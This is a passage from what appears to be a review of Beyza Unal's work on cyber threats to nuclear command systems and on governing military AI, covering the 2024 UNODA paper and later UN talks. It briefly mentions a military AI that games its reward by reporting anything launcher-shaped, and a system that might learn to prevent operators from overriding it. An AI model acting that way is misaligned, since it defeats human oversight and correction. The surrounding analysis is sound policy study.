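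Other critics accept that there is a danger but see it elsewhere. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay (2019) writes that the difficulty of getting covert control of nuclear command systems "cannot be overstated". He considers confused decisions and organisational breakdown the neglected risks.

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, put 580 players into 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a crisis. Some teams could hack the enemy's nuclear command system, some knew that their own was vulnerable, some were in both positions and some in neither. Overconfidence led teams that could hack the enemy to attack its nuclear forces more aggressively. Fear of being vulnerable did not push teams into striking first, but some vulnerable teams gave lower-level commanders the authority to launch or relied on automation, either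 of which could make an accident more likely.

The game counts against the idea that doubt about one's own weapons quickly leads to nuclear use, and it supports Unal and Lewis's warning about overconfidence. But players know that nobody will die, so real leaders might be more cautious or more frightened.

Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, names the Unal and Lewis paper among those that warn of this danger, and complains that far too much of the literature rests on "unfounded hypotheses" about what hackers can do and how leaders would react. Schneider instead examines how networks are built. When many different sensors watch for missiles, hacking one achieves little, because analysts can compare its data with the rest. The centres that combine all the data are more tempting targets. Schneider does not expect "Armageddon effects" and thinks the most dangerous attacks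 are those that corrupt data and destroy trust in it. Unal and Lewis argued something similar, but Schneider better explains which parts of the system matter most.

### Modernisation and AI since 2018

Schneider and colleagues report that the United States has set aside more than $77 billion to replace old analogue command equipment with digital technology. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) said that parts of the wider nuclear modernisation programme were likely to make cyber risks worse, and that reducing those risks might mean giving up some new capabilities. This is much the same concern that Unal and Lewis had about adding digital parts, but on a far larger scale.

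Later work on nuclear weapons systems also covers AI. According to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track launches, and advances in AI could change how officers process and verify warnings. Daryl Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into nuclear command and control, and repeats the 2018 warning about automation bias. Isabelle Williams's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (NTI, September 2026) calls for regular independent reviews of how AI could contribute to an accidental or unauthorised launch.

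Williams also cites evidence from the AI company Anthropic that states and other groups have tried to use advanced AI in cyber operations. If AI makes expert hacking easier, more groups could attempt what Unal thought only states could do. They would still need a way into closed networks and knowledge of unusual, often secret equipment, so a test in which an AI model breaks into a simulated company network is not evidence that it could breach a nuclear system. Such a test is more relevant to the contractors that make the parts, because they run ordinary company networks, which hackers were breaking into well before 2018.

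## The United Nations post and the 2024 paper on military AI

After Chatham House, Unal moved to UNODA, where she became head of the Science, Technology and International Security Unit. The earliest source for this post is her biography in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Unal and Richard, 2024), which UNODA published on 17 June. The biography does not include her start date or the unit's duties. The latest dated source for the post is UNODA's *United Nations Youth4Disarmament Forum hosts Expert Panel* (2025), an account of an event on 16 October 2025, so it is uncertain whether she still held the post in late 2026.

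While in the post, she gave talks on subjects close to her earlier work. At the October event, she said that many nuclear command systems and weapons factories still rely on outdated technology and fragile supply chains. According to Youth4Disarmament's *Youth Leaders Map the Nuclear–AI–Cyber Nexus and Call for Action* (2025), she warned in a July webinar that quantum computers threaten the encryption that protects launch procedures and early-warning data.

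### Who wrote the paper and what it draws on

Unal's co-author, Ulysse Richard, was a consultant in her unit and was finishing a master's degree at Sciences Po in Paris and Peking University. He was also a fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and was in the first group of a UN and Japanese scheme for young people working towards nuclear disarmament.

South Korea's foreign ministry funded the paper. UNODA and South Korea held a conference for it in Geneva on 4 and 5 December 2023, with about 150 participants and 39 speakers and chairs. Unal and Richard added desk research. The experts they thank include Unal's former co-author Yasmin Afina, by then at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Conference participants could use what they heard but could not reveal who had said it. This rule helps diplomats speak freely, but when the paper cites "experts" without a footnote,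 readers cannot judge how much weight to give them.

South Korea also co-leads one of the initiatives the paper assesses. According to its disclaimer, the paper gives the authors' own views, not those of UNODA or South Korea.

### Seven kinds of risk

AI in the military domain means all military uses of AI, including logistics, intelligence and decision support as well as weapons. Unal and Richard see benefits in many of them. AI could predict when an army will run short of fuel, help peacekeepers monitor a ceasefire, or give early warning of violence against civilians. They separate uses in weapons from other uses, but point out that one often supports the other. For example, software that finds troops in satellite images can warn of an attack or supply a list of targets.

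They sort the risks into seven kinds:

- faults in the technology itself, such as malfunction, bias and invented output;
- combinations of AI with other technologies, such as biotechnology and hacking tools;
- strategic risks, such as escalation and misunderstanding between states;
- problems in how people work with machines, such as trusting them too readily;
- misuse of civilian AI by states or armed groups;
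- legal risks to the rules of armed conflict;
- ethical risks, such as a weaker sense of moral responsibility for killing.

They sort malfunctions into four categories from Dan Hendrycks and three other machine learning researchers. Misalignment means a system does something its operator did not intend. A system that lacks robustness fails in unusual conditions. Poor monitoring means operators do not notice unexpected behaviour. "Systemic safety" covers problems in the wider setting in which people handle the system.

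In their mild example of misalignment, a self-driving car meant to save fuel takes a longer road to avoid traffic, and the passenger is late for a meeting. A military equivalent might be a surveillance program that its designers rewarded for finding missile launchers, and that learned to report anything of roughly the right shape. Neither system has broken, so a routine check for faults might find nothing wrong.

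Unal and Richard also describe current AI models as "brittle", meaning that they cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. That description was too sweeping for the general-purpose models of 2024, and it is even less true of today's. But they are right that nobody can test a system for every situation it might meet. Data collected in peacetime may not reflect wartime conditions, and an enemy will try to fool the system or insert false data into its training set.

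Opacity makes such failures harder to catch. With many machine learning systems, people can see what goes in and what comes out, but not why the system chose a particular target. Unal and Richard want designers to build in "contestability", features that help people question a machine's output instead of accepting it. They mention in passing that a system might unexpectedly learn to prevent operators from overriding it. This is one of the most serious possibilities in the paper, because questioning a machine's output is of little use if operators can't override it. Unal and Richard do not explain how this might happen or how an army could test for it.

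Bias could lead a targeting system to mistake civilians for fighters. Unal and Richard cite Joy Buolamwini's tests of commercial face-analysis software, which had an error rate of 0.8 per cent for light-skinned men and 34.7 per cent for dark-skinned women. They acknowledge that people are biased too, but argue that people can explain their decisions and answer for them. People can be held legally responsible for their decisions, but the claim that they can explain them fits less well with Unal's 2022 paper, which emphasised how much officers rely on intuition in a crisis.

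Combining AI with other technologies could also help people make weapons. In one experiment the paper cites, AI identified 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in six hours. Identifying a molecule is much easier than producing and using it, so the figure is weak evidence of how many new chemical weapons anyone could make.

### The case for slowing down

Unal and Richard's main strategic concern is speed. A system that acts on data before anyone has checked it might respond to a false alarm or attack civilians. If rival armies both use such systems, a mistake could escalate before either government understands what has happened. The people running a system may not realise that a situation falls outside its training. Competition makes these risks worse, since a government anxious to get ahead may neglect safety.

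They therefore want governments to slow high-risk decisions down and keep them under meaningful human control or oversight, so that commanders have more chance to notice an error before it does any harm. They do not think a decision should be automated just because an army can build a system that reacts faster than people can think.

Armies want AI largely because it is fast. In replies that the UN Secretary-General summarised in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), governments described speed as a chief advantage of AI but listed the loss of decision time as a concern. Warships already carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor might react too late. Officers choosing which building to bomb the next day can slow down much more easily.

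A government may also be reluctant to slow down if it thinks its rivals will not. Unal and Richard do not explain how states could slow down together or check that others had kept their word. Faster analysis could give commanders more time to think, but only if they do not use the time saved to attack more targets.

In the paper, Unal and Richard write surprisingly little about nuclear weapons given Unal's background, and none of their recommendations deals specifically with the subject. They warn that AI in strategic weapons could make miscalculation more likely, partly because older technologies had limits that people understood and often had physical safeguards. AI could also add weak points and new routes to escalation in nuclear systems, they write, which extends Unal's 2018 argument about false information in a crisis. They are particularly worried about AI in "pre-delegation", in which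 leaders hand over nuclear launch authority in advance.

### Human control, legal review and accountability

Lethal autonomous weapons systems are weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, though states have not agreed on a single definition. They can work without AI, but AI can let them operate in less predictable surroundings or when an enemy is jamming communications.

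Unal and Richard report that states generally agree on keeping human control throughout a weapon's life, but that the degree needed may vary with what the weapon does. In 2023 a UN group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons concluded that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of an operation, and train the operators. Such limits are useful because people set them in advance and do not have to keep up with the machine. Unal and Richard suggest that states could also restrict these weapons in populated areas and require a person to take part in selecting targets and firing.

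Some experts think machines could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they might aim more precisely. Unal and Richard call this "problematic". They argue that uncertainty on the battlefield could lead a machine to go beyond its original goal, and that machines have no moral judgement. The first argument is incomplete, because frightened or exhausted soldiers also make mistakes and the paper does not compare error rates. The Secretary-General has since accepted that AI could make military operations more accurate. The moral argument does not depend on accuracy, because even a precise machine cannot take responsibility for killing someone.

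Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, would break international law. An AI system that keeps learning may change after lawyers approve it, so they would have to review it repeatedly. The duty may not cover every military use of AI, and a program that helps an officer choose a target raises different questions from one that carries out the attack.

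Unal and Richard suggest that governments should use contracts to require defence and AI companies to carry out legal reviews too, but say these cannot replace a state's own review. A company has an interest in passing its own product, so its findings would be most useful as information for government lawyers to check. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

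International law applies to states and people, not to machines, but the person responsible for an unlawful attack might be a developer, an operator or a commander. Responsibility may also change over a system's life. Unal and Richard say the law on accountability is unsettled and call for more research on when a state is responsible.

### Three options for governance

Unal and Richard present three options for governing military AI. They think states could combine them so that some governance would remain if one failed.

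The first is to use the UN's existing disarmament bodies. Almost every state could take part, including those that may face these weapons but cannot build them. The General Assembly is the most practical place to start because it can pass a resolution or create a working group by majority vote. The Conference on Disarmament discussed military AI informally in August 2023, and Pakistan argued there for legal limits, but the conference works by consensus and has not produced a treaty since the 1990s. The UN Disarmament Commission, which makes recommendations, failed to agree on anything substantive between 1999 and 2017. States could also address AI under existing treaties, though each covers only part of the problem.

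The second option is a new UN agency, which could bring scattered work together. China's Global AI Governance Initiative supports an international institution for AI. Other governments doubt that one body could deal with such a varied technology, or prefer national rules for each sector. States would also have to decide whether the agency should deal with malicious uses. Unal and Richard say that even if it did, it would not cover every military use of AI. They discuss this option only briefly and do not say what powers the agency might have.

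The third option is to work outside the UN, where willing governments can move faster and bring in companies and researchers. The Netherlands and South Korea launched a series of conferences called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in February 2023, and 57 governments had endorsed its call to action by March 2024. The United States launched its own political declaration at the first conference, with ten measures and 54 supporters by March 2024. Both are voluntary, and neither China nor Russia joined the American declaration. In 2025 some governments complained to the UN that such initiatives could fragment the rules and ignore the views of states that were not involved.

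The paper's first recommendation is to start a process at the UN, because that would include the states affected by military AI as well as those that make it. It would also include the states most opposed to new rules. Unal and Richard ask whether the aim should be shared understanding, lower tension, agreed norms or binding law, and answer that all four could complement one another. That is probably as much as a UN official could comfortably say, even in a personal capacity, but governments are most divided over the choice between norms and binding law.

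The practical recommendations are more specific. Governments should:

- test military AI and allow outside auditors to examine it;
- train officers to challenge what it tells them;
- help developing countries carry out their own legal reviews.

Unal and Richard also want companies to report voluntarily on how they test for extreme risks, and suggest that companies give governments early access to new models. A company cannot test for some national security risks itself, because the necessary information is secret.

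### UN discussions since 2024

The General Assembly took up military AI in December 2024, during the first session in which it could have added the agenda item the paper suggested. Its resolution 79/239 asked for governments' views on uses of AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. The paper probably did not prompt the resolution, since the Netherlands and South Korea, which sponsored it, were already working on the subject through REAIM.

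Thirty-one states and the European Union replied in time for the Secretary-General's report of June 2025, but the United States did not. Some governments wanted a binding agreement, while others thought new law was unnecessary for now. Some objected that "meaningful human control" was poorly defined and could hold back legitimate research. Argentina wanted to guarantee significant human control but avoid premature regulation.

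They also disagreed about where to negotiate. Some preferred the expert group on autonomous weapons, but others said that its mandate was too specific and that not every state belonged to the treaty under which it met. Several proposed a new working group, which others considered inappropriate. The Secretary-General recommended steps towards a dedicated process open to all states. He also urged the nuclear powers to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was more specific than anything Unal and Richard had recommended on the subject.

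UNODA ran its own discussions in 2025, again with South Korean money. It held two webinars in March, with 205 and 187 people attending, and a meeting of 33 delegates on 2 July. According to UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025*, participants worried that faster decisions would leave commanders less time to understand a machine's recommendations. They also noted that an officer might ignore accurate advice because it contradicted their existing beliefs. Some suggested "red lines" for AI in nuclear decisions. The summary lists Richard as the contact and does not mention Unal.

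In September 2025 the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which grew out of REAIM, published its report *Responsible by Design*. The commission wanted developers to consider responsibility from the beginning rather than add it to a finished weapon. Unal and Richard had also argued for attention to the whole life of a system, starting before the design stage.

The General Assembly's next resolution, in December 2025, led to an informal exchange in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. UNODA organised it, and Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, called it the first such gathering under UN auspices. The United States did not attend. Participants considered proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge and information exchanges. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, and the participants reached no consensus, though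 most agreed that more talks would be useful.

Unal and Richard wrote in 2024 that it was unclear how, and on what scale, armies were using AI in active conflicts. Klare reports that American forces used a system called Maven to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. This shows one way an army used AI in a war, but not how often officers rejected Maven's suggestions or whether the system made attacks on civilians more or less likely.

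The number of UN efforts has continued to grow. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the recent discussions as a new forum. UNIDIR has a permanent centre for AI, peace and security (UNIDIR, 2026), and ABC News reported another UN initiative in October (*New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). The same month, UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, warned that AI was reducing the role of human judgement in war, including in the nuclear domain, according to Global Issues (*AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare*, 2026).

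The separate talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from major arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the agreement. It left open whether the rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The talks work by consensus, so either country can block a result. The General Assembly could outvote them, but its resolutions would not oblige them to change their weapons.
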